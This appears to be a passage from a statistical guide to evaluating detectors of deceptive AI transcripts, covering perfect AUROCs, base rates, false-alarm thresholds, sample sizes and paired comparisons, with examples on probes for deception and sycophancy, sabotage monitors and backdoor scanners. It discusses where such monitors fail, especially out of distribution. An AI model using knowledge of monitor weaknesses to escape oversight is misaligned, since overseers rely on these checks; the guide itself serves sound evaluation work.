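A perfect result is much stronger evidence that a detector beats chance than that it performs well. A permutation test measures the evidence against chance by reassigning the labels. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of the twenty transcripts "deceptive", and only one of them puts the ten highest scores in that group. If the scores had nothing to do with deception, each labelling would be equally likely, so the p-value is 1 in 184,756, or about 0.000005. Setting k to 1 in the perfect-separation formula gives the same number.

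A detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 would get a p-value that small by luck in one test out of fourteen, so the p-value doesn't show that a detector is nearly flawless. With five transcripts in each class, the p-value is 1 in 252, which is highly significant by most journals' standards, but the lower bound on AUROC from separate pairs is only 0.55.

The test excludes only scores that are unrelated to the labels, not every detector with an AUROC of 0.5. An unusual detector that scores half of all deceptive transcripts above every honest one and the other half below has an AUROC of 0.5, yet in a test with ten of each, it ranks all ten deceptive transcripts above all ten honest ones once in 1,024 tests on average.

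The relabelling has to follow the design of the study. If each scenario has one honest and one deceptive version, as in Bajwa and Poesio's smaller test, labels can only be swapped within a scenario. Ten scenarios allow 2¹⁰ labellings, so a perfect score has a p-value of 1 in 1,024. If the transcripts are paraphrases of two deceptive and two honest scenarios, all paraphrases of a scenario must keep the same label. That allows only six labellings, so a perfect score has a p-value of 0.17.

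### A sepsis test with an AUROC of 1.000

In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) examined a perfect score in a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used public data on gene activity in 242 sepsis patients and 42 healthy volunteers. An automatic procedure chose ten of 9,983 genes and fitted a formula that turned their activity into a score. When Kolev and colleagues applied the formula unchanged to 53 people from another hospital, 28 with septic shock and 25 healthy, every patient scored higher than every healthy person.

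They considered a Wilson interval on the 700 patient-volunteer pairs, which would have run from 0.995 to 1.000, but rejected it because the pairs are all drawn from the same 53 people. Instead, they reported that no two-sided interval could be estimated and gave a one-sided lower bound of 0.887, based on the 25 pairs that can be formed without reusing anyone. They attribute this bound to the rule of three, but that rule gives 1 − 3/25 = 0.88, while 0.887 comes from the exact formula, 0.05^(1/25). The Fᵏ model would give about 0.97.

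Kolev and colleagues also reported that the highest score among the volunteers was 0.142 and the lowest among the patients was 0.419. A gap that wide rules out ties or rounding as the cause of the perfect score. It doesn't raise the bound, because stretching the scale would widen the gap without changing the AUROC. A perfect order also doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, since the test missed two of the 28 patients at the threshold of 0.5 that Kolev and colleagues had fixed beforehand.

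They recommend that papers with a perfect AUROC give the score, the reason there is no interval, a conservative bound and the gap. Also reporting the number of independent cases in each class lets readers compute their own bound.

Kolev and colleagues tested whether the result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels in the original data and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of genes, 1,000 times. None of the resulting formulas separated the 53 people perfectly, so the p-value was 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. This test is more demanding than relabelling the 53 final scores, because it accounts for any chance patterns the procedure might have picked up.

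They then drew 2,000 random sets of ten genes and fitted each in the same way as the chosen ten. On average, the random sets had an AUROC of 0.960 on the 53 people, and 12.5% of them also reached 1.000. Among sets drawn from the 300 genes that had passed the procedure's first filter, 67.6% reached 1.000. Sepsis changes so much in the blood that 83% of all the genes differed significantly between patients and healthy people, so nearly any ten could separate the two groups well. The groups also differed in age and sex, which by themselves gave an AUROC of 0.884, almost exactly the lower bound for the gene test.

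Doctors need a blood test that shows which of their very ill patients have an infection, and rarely need one to tell a patient in septic shock from a healthy volunteer. When Kolev and colleagues used the same procedure to compare sepsis patients with 75 intensive-care patients who had no infection, the AUROC fell to 0.730 (95% interval 0.642 to 0.818). At the threshold of 0.5, the test labelled 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic.

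The 0.730 comes from formulas refitted so that none scored a patient it had been trained on, while the 1.000 comes from the frozen formula. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because the frozen formula reached 0.733 on the same patients. A bigger weakness is that all these patients came from the original dataset, and nobody has yet repeated the harder comparison outside it.

The bound of 0.887 was still valid for other septic-shock patients and healthy volunteers like those tested, but no bound computed from those 53 people could be used to predict how the test would do on anyone else. Evaluations of deception detectors can have the same limitation if the honest transcripts are too easy to tell from deceptive ones.

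### Scores just below the ceiling

An AUROC of 0.99 or 0.999 gives an interval with some width, but often far too little. On the original sepsis patients and volunteers, the AUROC was 0.999, with a bootstrap interval of 0.996 to 1.000. Kolev and colleagues point out that the interval is narrow because nearly every resample reproduces the almost complete separation between patients and volunteers. The bootstrap also kept the chosen genes fixed. When they repeated the whole procedure in each of 200 resamples, the interval widened slightly, to 0.991 to 1.000.

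In 199 of those 200 repetitions, the new formula also perfectly separated the 53 people from the other hospital. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of training data. But every formula was scored on the same 53 people, so the repetitions don't show how the result would vary with different people.

A single mistake in the running example shows how unreliable these intervals are. If the lowest-scoring deceptive transcript had come just below the highest-scoring honest one, the detector would have ranked 99 of the 100 pairs correctly. The usual methods then give very different intervals:

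| Method | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.99 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain, DeLong standard error | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Bootstrap within each class | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Logit, DeLong standard error | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Logit, Hanley-McNeil shortcut | 0.49 to 1.00 |

For a detector that made no mistakes, the lower limit at the same confidence level is 0.69 from separate pairs and 0.85 from the Fᵏ model. The plain and bootstrap intervals therefore give a detector with one mistake a much higher lower limit than the results would justify for a detector with none. This is an extreme case of the underestimated standard errors that Cleves found in small samples. The shortcut gives too low a limit here, because its standard error is large for a test with only one wrong pair and the logit scale magnifies it.

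A simple safeguard is to calculate the lower limit for a perfect score on the same number of cases and never report a lower limit above that.

### Scores that don't exist

AUROC compares positives with negatives, so it is undefined unless a test has at least one of each. AuditBench has no clean models, so AUROC can't be computed on it. If a class has exactly one case, the AUROC is defined, but DeLong's formula can't estimate its variance because it divides by the number of cases in that class minus one, which is zero.

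A class can also be empty during a calculation, for example when an unstratified bootstrap draws no positives. pROC ignores such resamples and prints a warning, so the interval is based only on resamples that include both classes. Similarly, if a researcher calculates an AUROC for each type of deception and one type has no honest transcripts to compare with, the average across types silently covers fewer types than the paper lists.

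A detector that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie and counts half. This would happen if a monitor rated all twenty transcripts 0 out of 10, or if a broken probe always returned the same number. Every transcript's share of correct comparisons is then 0.5, so DeLong's standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.5. That interval looks like a precise finding that the detector is no better than chance. If a detector gave varied scores but was no better than chance, its interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.76. A paper should report the ties, because they may point to a bug or to a rating scale that is too coarse.

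Perfect separation can make other measures undefined. Kolev and colleagues list the calibration intercept and slope of their sepsis test as "not estimable" for the 53 people. Calibration is whether a score of 0.8, for example, corresponds to an 80% chance of sepsis. The intercept and slope come from fitting a curve that relates the scores to the true status. When the two groups' scores don't overlap, a steeper curve always fits better, so there is no best-fitting curve.

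Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. If a detector flags nothing, precision is 0/0. Software may report this as 0, 1 or a blank, depending on convention, and reporting it as 1 can make a useless detector look excellent. Ge and colleagues compared their scanner with an older method called activation clustering. Against one type of backdoor, the older method caught none of the infected models, yet the results table lists its precision as 1.000. Its average precision over all attacks is also 1.000, with the undefined value counted as 1.

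The same row gives an F1 score of 0.500, but F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the detection rate), is 0 for a detector that catches nothing. Every value in the F1 column matches plain accuracy on equal numbers of infected and clean models, where a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.500.

Reporting the counts avoids confusion about an undefined score. If a detector flags none of ten deceptive transcripts and none of ten honest ones, its precision is undefined, but the counts still put a one-sided upper limit of 26% on its detection rate.

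## Showing that false alarms are rare

In the running example, the detector flagged none of ten honest transcripts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, a company that ran it on a million honest transcripts would get 260,000 false alarms. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000. Real monitors can handle more than a million transcripts. OpenAI ran one on its internal coding agents for five months, and according to SecurityBrief, it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, or at most about one per 10,000 trajectories. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts.

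### The share of alarms that are true

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a million transcripts, it would give these results:

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are true, or 8%. If π is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

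share of alarms that are true = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Catching every deceptive transcript would raise the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When nearly all the traffic is honest, the false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000 in a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts would be needed to check the false alarms. If a network receives about 120 million packets an hour and 0.37% of them trigger false alarms, it produces 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check twelve an hour, every shift needs about 37,000 analysts.

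The number is so large partly because Erbacher counts alarms per packet. The unit also matters for language models, because a monitor that checks every step of a transcript has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 16 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 15% of honest transcripts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

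Positives are much more common in benchmarks than in use, so precision measured on a benchmark is usually too high. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for made-up references in papers, recalculates precision for realistic base rates. If 2% of references are made up, only 4% of the references GPT-5.1 flags are made up. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are unethical and requires monitors to miss at most 25% of them, with at least 70% of alarms true. A monitor that misses exactly 25% meets this standard if its false-alarm rate is at most 2.8%. If only one case in 1,000 were unethical, its false-alarm rate would have to be at most about 0.03%.

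*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10% instead of the F1 score, because F1 depends on how common misuse is in the test. A 10% cap still allows too many false alarms when misuse is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful transcript and flagged 10% of the harmless ones would be right about only 1% of the transcripts it flagged.

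### Equal AUROCs, unequal detection rates

The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and an operator who can tolerate only 1% uses a sliver of that range. Three imaginary detectors with the same AUROC show how much can differ there:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can't tell 10% of deceptive transcripts from honest ones | 0.95 | 90% |
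| Has bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both classes | 0.95 | 50% |
| Can't tell 10% of honest transcripts from deceptive ones | 0.95 | 10% |

The detectors in the top and bottom rows both have an AUROC of 0.95, because each ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the other 10% at chance. The top detector scores 90% of deceptive transcripts above every honest one, so it can catch these without any false alarms. The bottom detector gives a tenth of honest transcripts the same range of scores as deceptive ones. To flag only 1% of honest transcripts, its operator has to set the threshold above nine in ten of these look-alikes, and the detector then misses nine in ten deceptive transcripts.

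Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely at low false-alarm rates. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 had fairly similar AUROCs for detecting sabotage. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the monitor did.

### What the number of negatives permits

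With n negatives, the measured false-alarm rate can only be a multiple of 1/n. A test with 50 honest transcripts can give 0% or 2%, but not 1%. With fewer than 100 honest transcripts, the only measured rate at or below 1% is zero, so a "detection rate at 1% false alarms" is the detection rate with the threshold above every honest score.

Tied scores can also be an obstacle. If a monitor rates transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of the honest ones a 10, no threshold on that scale has a false-alarm rate between 0% and 3%.

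Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes more negatives than measuring a rate of 1%. By the exact one-sided limit, it takes 299 independent honest transcripts without an alarm, in line with the rule of three. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Tests that allow an alarm or two need more:

| False alarms in the test | Negatives needed to show a rate below 1% | Negatives needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
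| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A good detector can easily fail the smallest of these tests, which requires 299 transcripts without an alarm. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. One with a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still fails about a quarter of the time, but it passes 92% of the time when the test uses 473 transcripts and allows one alarm. Researchers have to choose the row in advance, because adding transcripts after an alarm gives the detector extra chances to pass.

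### A threshold at the highest negative score

These sample sizes assume the threshold is already fixed. A common way to set it is to run the detector on n negatives and use the highest score as the threshold. The measured false-alarm rate on those negatives is then zero by construction, but the true rate depends on which negatives were in the sample.

The true rate exceeds some value a only if all n negatives scored below the cut-off that a share a of all negatives would exceed. Each negative does so with probability 1 − a, so

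P(true false-alarm rate > a) = (1 − a)ⁿ

This is the Beta(1, n) distribution, and its mean is 1/(n + 1).

| Negatives used to set the threshold | Mean true false-alarm rate | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

With 50 negatives, the threshold will flag 2% of honest transcripts on average, but there is a 5% chance that it will flag more than 5.8%.

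If the threshold is the kth highest score among n negatives, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that this result requires independent scores from a single distribution. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the average over possible sets of negatives, requires only that the new case and the negatives be interchangeable.

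The difference between the two guarantees matters in practice. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of agents that scan a network together while each looks harmless. It sets the threshold at the third highest score from 299 harmless traffic streams, so a new harmless stream has the intended 1% chance (3 in 300) of exceeding it. But this 1% is an average over all the sets of 299 streams the researchers might have collected. For any one set, the true false alarm rate has a 42% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 2.1%. Using the highest score as the threshold would reduce the 42% chance to 5%, but the detector would miss more attacks.

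### Why the final test needs fresh cases

Researchers who choose a threshold using the test cases tend to pick one that suits the quirks of those cases. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect in samples drawn from a large database. When the best cutoff was chosen separately for each sample, the detection rate was overstated by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000.

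An interval is also exact only if the threshold was chosen on separate data, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes. The researchers had only one dataset for their antibody test, so they considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the average for negative samples. This limited how much they could fit the threshold to chance patterns in the data, but they still describe their intervals as approximate.

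Once the threshold is fixed on separate data, the intervals for a detection rate and a false-alarm rate apply to it as usual. A claim about the detection rate *at 1% false alarms* is harder to support, because nobody knows exactly which threshold gives 1%. An error in the threshold changes the detection rate as well. In large samples, when the threshold comes from n₋ negatives,

SE² = D(1 − D)/n₊ + s² × F(1 − F)/n₋

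where n₊ is the number of positives and s is the slope of the ROC curve, or how many points the detection rate rises for each extra point of false alarms. The first term is the ordinary variance of a rate. The second is the variance of the false-alarm rate, scaled by the slope.

Good detectors usually have a steep ROC curve at low false-alarm rates. For the detector with bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.95, the slope is about 15 at a 1% false-alarm rate, where it detects 50% of positives. With 500 cases per class, the standard error of that detection rate is 7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the threshold were known exactly. The standard error of the AUROC would be only about 0.007.

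Setting the threshold from only a few negatives can make the result almost meaningless. If the same detector's threshold were the highest of 50 honest scores, its true detection rate would fall between 22% and 78% in nine out of ten repeats of the study. Testing it on thousands of deceptive transcripts would give a precise detection rate for that threshold, but another team that set its threshold the same way could get a very different rate.

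The bootstrap can account for an uncertain threshold if the threshold is set again in each resample. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, give an example in which a neurological scale was used to predict which of 141 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage would do badly. At a fixed threshold of 4.5, the interval for the detection rate ran from 26% to 54%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate ran from about 1% to 11%. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, the interval for the detection rate ran from 33% to 69%. Robin and colleagues say that these intervals are answers to different questions, and that it is wrong to report only the detection rate's interval for a fixed threshold. The bootstrap is less trustworthy for a threshold at the very top of the scores, because no resample can contain a higher honest score than the original data did.

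### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio report detection rates at 1% false alarms alongside AUROCs. Besides their deception probes, they trained five probes for high-stakes situations, such as a user worried that a dam might fail, and five for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They tested every probe in distribution, on held-out cases like the training data, and out of distribution, on different kinds of cases. Half the cases in each test are negatives. The table shows the probe with the highest AUROC in each test:

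| Test | Cases | AUROC (95% interval) | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception, in distribution | about 122 | 1.000 (1.00 to 1.00) | n/a |
| Deception, identical answers | 54 | 0.992 (0.97 to 1.00) | n/a |
| Deception, role-play | 742 | 0.706 (0.67 to 0.74) | 7.8% |
| High stakes, in distribution | 1,000 | 0.996 (0.99 to 1.00) | 94.4% |
| High stakes, real conversations | 2,984 | 0.774 (0.76 to 0.79) | 5.1% |
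| Sycophancy, in distribution | 694 | 0.976 (0.97 to 0.98) | 86.2% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 1,000 | 0.879 (0.86 to 0.90) | 20.0% |

The detection rate falls much further than the AUROC when probes are tested out of distribution. The high-stakes probe that did best in distribution caught 94.4% of cases in that setting and 7.3% on the real conversations, where its AUROC was still 0.755. On the role-play test, three of the five deception probes caught less than 2% of deceptive transcripts at a 1% false alarm rate, hardly more than the 1% that random flagging would catch. One of these three had an AUROC of 0.669, with an interval well above 0.5.

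In the table for all five probes, some probes have similar AUROCs but very different detection rates. Two high-stakes probes had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968 in distribution but caught 39.8% and 68.4% of cases. In the arithmetic test, two sycophancy probes scored 0.879 and 0.861, with overlapping intervals, and caught 20% and 5%. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because they think the ranking of cases is what matters for monitoring, but at a low false-alarm rate only the top of the ranking matters.

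They print "n/a (<100 neg)" when a test has fewer than 100 negatives, which is better than printing a detection rate that readers would misunderstand. In the test with identical answers, a threshold at the highest of the 27 honest scores would have an average true false-alarm rate of 3.6%, with a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 10.5%. But 100 negatives is a bare minimum, because a threshold that flags exactly one of 100 honest transcripts has an average true false-alarm rate of 2%, and the rate could be as high as 4.7%.

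Bajwa and Poesio give intervals for the AUROCs but not for the detection rates. The 7.8% in the role-play test is 29 of 371 deceptive transcripts, which gives a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 11.0% if the threshold is treated as known. A measured false-alarm rate of at most 1% allows up to three false alarms among the 371 honest transcripts, and with three, the true rate at that threshold could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The detection rates would also hold in use only if an operator could find the right threshold for each new kind of data. Bajwa and Poesio say that no threshold is comparable between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, so a threshold from the training setting might give a very different false-alarm rate in use.

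### Partial AUROC

The partial AUROC is a compromise between the full AUROC and the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 10%. Dividing it by that maximum gives the average detection rate over that range.

A perfect detector has a partial area of only 0.1 for a range of 0% to 10%, so many researchers rescale it with a formula that MedCalc credits to McClish (1989):

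standardised partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (P − P_chance) / (P_perfect − P_chance))

P is the measured area, and the other two terms are the areas for a chance detector and a perfect detector over the same range. The result is 0.5 for the chance detector and 1 for the perfect one. For false-alarm rates up to 1%, the three imaginary detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 would have standardised partial AUROCs of 0.95, 0.69 and 0.52.

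However, the partial area depends on very few negatives. Up to a 1% false alarm rate, it compares the positives only with the highest-scoring 1% of negatives, or about four transcripts in a test with 371 negatives. In the example from Robin and colleagues, the neurological scale's partial area up to a 10% false alarm rate was 3.1%, out of a possible 10%. The interval ran from 1.6% to 5.0%, or 0.56 to 0.74 when standardised.

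Statisticians disagree about how serious this drawback is. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can have too little power and depend strongly on the chosen range. For pooling several studies, *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* favours the full area on balance, partly because the partial area is sensitive to differences between studies. However, *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) argues that tests based on partial areas often have more power. Ma, Bandos and colleagues (2013), in *On use of partial area under the ROC curve*, found that widening the range can make the standardised estimate either more or less certain. A narrow range uses fewer negatives, but it can focus on the part of the curve where two detectors differ most.

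Ma and colleagues also proved that, for the usual shapes of ROC curve, the standardised value rises as the range widens. A score of 0.8 over false-alarm rates up to 10% is therefore less impressive than the same score over rates up to 1%, and researchers who choose the range after seeing the curve can make a detector look better. The choice of range can also determine whether two tests differ significantly. Robin and colleagues found no significant difference between the neurological scale and a blood protein at low false-alarm rates (p = 0.8), but a clear one at detection rates above 90% (p = 0.005). They wanted a test with few false alarms, so only the first comparison was relevant.

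## Choosing the number of cases and comparing two detectors

How many cases a test needs depends on its purpose. Researchers plan for *precision*, meaning a narrow interval, when they want to know how good one detector is. They plan for *power*, meaning a good chance of detecting a difference, when they want to know whether one detector beats another. A study can be large enough for one purpose and much too small for the other.

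### Planning for a narrow interval

To plan for precision, researchers run an interval formula backwards. If they expect a detection rate of p and want the 95% interval to extend a distance E on each side, the number of deceptive transcripts they need is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For an expected rate of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives a sample size (n) of 139 cases. The formula comes from the Wald interval, so it is unreliable for tests with fewer than about five expected misses.

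All 139 transcripts must be positives. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) shows that researchers who can't choose which cases are positive have to collect many more. If a fifth of the cases are positive, they need 692 cases for the same margin. If one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive, they would need about 138,000, which is a good reason to construct deceptive transcripts instead of waiting for them.

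Monti and colleagues give an example in which an expected AUROC of 0.9 and an interval 0.1 wide require 158 cases, or 79 per class. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives the same number, because the standard error first drops below 0.1/3.92, or 0.0255, at 79 cases per class. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases, 314 per class. If the true AUROC is 0.8, an interval 0.1 wide takes 151 cases per class, so it is safer to plan for the lowest plausible AUROC. When cases come in clusters, researchers also have to multiply these numbers by the design effect.

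### Planning to detect a difference

Suppose two detectors have true detection rates p₁ and p₂, and each is tested on its own set of deceptive transcripts. The number each detector needs is

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The first square root measures the noise in the comparison if the detectors are equally good, and the second measures the noise if they differ as supposed.

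For rates of 90% and 70%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.109 and 0.461. Squaring their sum and dividing by 0.04 gives 61.6, so each detector needs 62 transcripts. For rates of 95% and 90%, each needs 435.

With ten transcripts per detector, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small two-by-two tables, would detect a difference between detection rates of 90% and 70% only about 6% of the time. Even with 62 transcripts per detector, the size of the difference is still uncertain. If the observed rates are 90% and 70%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 to 34 percentage points.

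When the number of cases is fixed, the same formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the study has 80% power to detect. With 20 transcripts per detector, a study can reliably distinguish a detector that catches 90% only from one that catches about 50% or less. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) raised this problem for language research, where small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements. Miller recommends the calculation for language model evaluations, and his version also allows for sampling several answers to each question.

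### Comparing verdicts on the same cases

Two detectors can usually score the same transcripts, which reduces the number of cases needed and often makes the comparison more precise. McNemar's test compares their verdicts using only the *discordant* cases, which exactly one detector got right. If the detectors are equally good, each discordant case is as likely to favour one as the other.

If all k discordant cases favour the same detector, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Five give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant difference takes at least six discordant cases, however many cases there are in total. If some favour the other detector, it takes more:

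| Cases favouring the worse detector | Cases needed in favour of the better one | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

In the running example, the detector caught all ten deceptive transcripts. A second detector tested on the same ten would have to miss at least six for the difference in detection rates to be significant under the exact test. Pairing doesn't help here because it works by cancelling mistakes that both detectors make, and the first detector made none.

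The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it finds a difference that doesn't exist, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate never exceeded 3.7%, and it averaged 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. With this version, five discordant cases in one direction are enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.031). The mid-p test doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, but its rate stayed below 5% in every scenario.

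Fagerland and colleagues also accept the usual large-sample version, whose error rate never exceeded 5.4%. But under that version, a result is significant (p = 0.046) when there are only four discordant cases and all favor the same detector, although four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant cases. Either the exact or the mid-p test is defensible for a small study if the researchers choose it before seeing the verdicts.

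### How much pairing saves

The number of cases a paired comparison needs depends on how often the detectors disagree. If ψ is the share of discordant cases and d the difference between the two rates, then

n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − d²))² / d²

For detectors that catch 90% and 70%, ψ is 0.34 if their mistakes are unrelated, and n is 65. Testing each detector on a separate set would take 124 transcripts in total. If the better detector catches everything the other one catches, ψ falls to 0.20 and n to 37. This formula uses a large-sample approximation, and the exact test needs a few more transcripts.

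Language models often fail on the same questions, so pairing saves a lot in practice. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between five small open models on four benchmarks. In the median comparison, an unpaired design would have needed 2.15 times as many questions for each model. (Kotawala credits the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.)

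Even large benchmarks can be too small to rank similar models. Kotawala checked whether each benchmark had enough questions to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. In 11 of the 40 comparisons it did not, including all seven with a gap of two points or less. This standard is stricter than ordinary significance because it amounts to requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but that was too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten, and for six after adjusting for clustering by subject. One gap of 6.6 points seemed to need only 432 questions, but it needed 13,621 after the adjustment because the difference between the models varied so much by subject.

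### Comparing AUROCs on the same cases

DeLong's method needs only one change to compare two AUROCs from the same cases. Researchers work out each case's share of correctly ranked pairs for both detectors, subtract one share from the other, and apply the usual steps to the differences. In this example, detector A is the one from the six-transcript test used earlier, and detector B is a made-up rival:

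| Transcript | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deceptive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| deceptive | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| deceptive | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| honest | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| honest | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| honest | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.67, a difference of 0.22. The variance of the differences is 0.037 in each class. Dividing each variance by three and adding the results gives a squared standard error of 0.025, so the standard error is 0.157. It would have been 0.314 if the two AUROCs had come from separate sets of transcripts. Even with pairing, the difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which isn't significant.

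A paired bootstrap also resamples within each class, but it calculates both AUROCs on the same resample and gives an interval for their difference. Drawing separate resamples for the two detectors would lose the benefit of pairing. Neither method works if both detectors separate the classes perfectly, because every difference is then zero.

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases per class a paired comparison needs for 80% power:

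| Correlation between the two tests | Type of score | AUROC of 0.80 against 0.90 | AUROC of 0.80 against 0.82 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | continuous | 107 | 2,807 |
| 0.3 | ratings | 142 | 3,709 |
| 0.8 | continuous | 36 | 909 |
| 0.8 | ratings | 76 | 1,899 |

If each detector is tested on separate cases, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 142 cases per class per detector for comparing AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90. Emir and colleagues conclude that continuous scores need 24% to 53% fewer cases than ratings. But they used a different variance formula for each type of score, so some of that difference may come from the formulas.

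### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

Two detectors can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a significant difference. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, drawing on Greenland and colleagues, lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference. If the detectors are tested on separate cases and their estimates have equal standard errors, the 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77.

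With paired cases, the separate intervals are even less useful, because they contain no information about which cases the detectors disagreed on. Suppose detector A catches 45 of 50 deceptive transcripts and detector B catches 38 of the same 50. The Wilson intervals are 79% to 96% and 63% to 86%, which overlap. But the result of the comparison depends on the discordant cases:

| | Only A caught it | Only B caught it | Exact p-value |
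| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A caught everything that B caught | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| A and B missed different transcripts | 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

Both rows have the same detection rates and the same intervals, but the difference is significant only in the upper row. A paper that compares detectors should therefore report the discordant counts or an interval for the difference between the rates.

### When a difference is not significant

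The p-value of 0.14 in the lower row doesn't show that the detectors are equally good. The difference is 14 points, with an approximate 95% interval of −2 to 30 points, so detector B could be far worse.

*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero unless it covers the whole population. But researchers can show that a difference is too small to matter. They choose an *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference they would care about. For example, a common margin for back pain on a 100-millimetre scale is 9 millimetres, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure with two one-sided tests, one against a difference above the margin and one against a difference below minus the margin. If both are significant at 5%, the two detectors are equivalent for practical purposes.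 This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin.

Showing that two detectors are equivalent takes many cases. If they have the same true detection rate and disagree on 10% of deceptive transcripts, an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points needs about 343 transcripts for 80% power. With a margin of ten percentage points, it needs 86.

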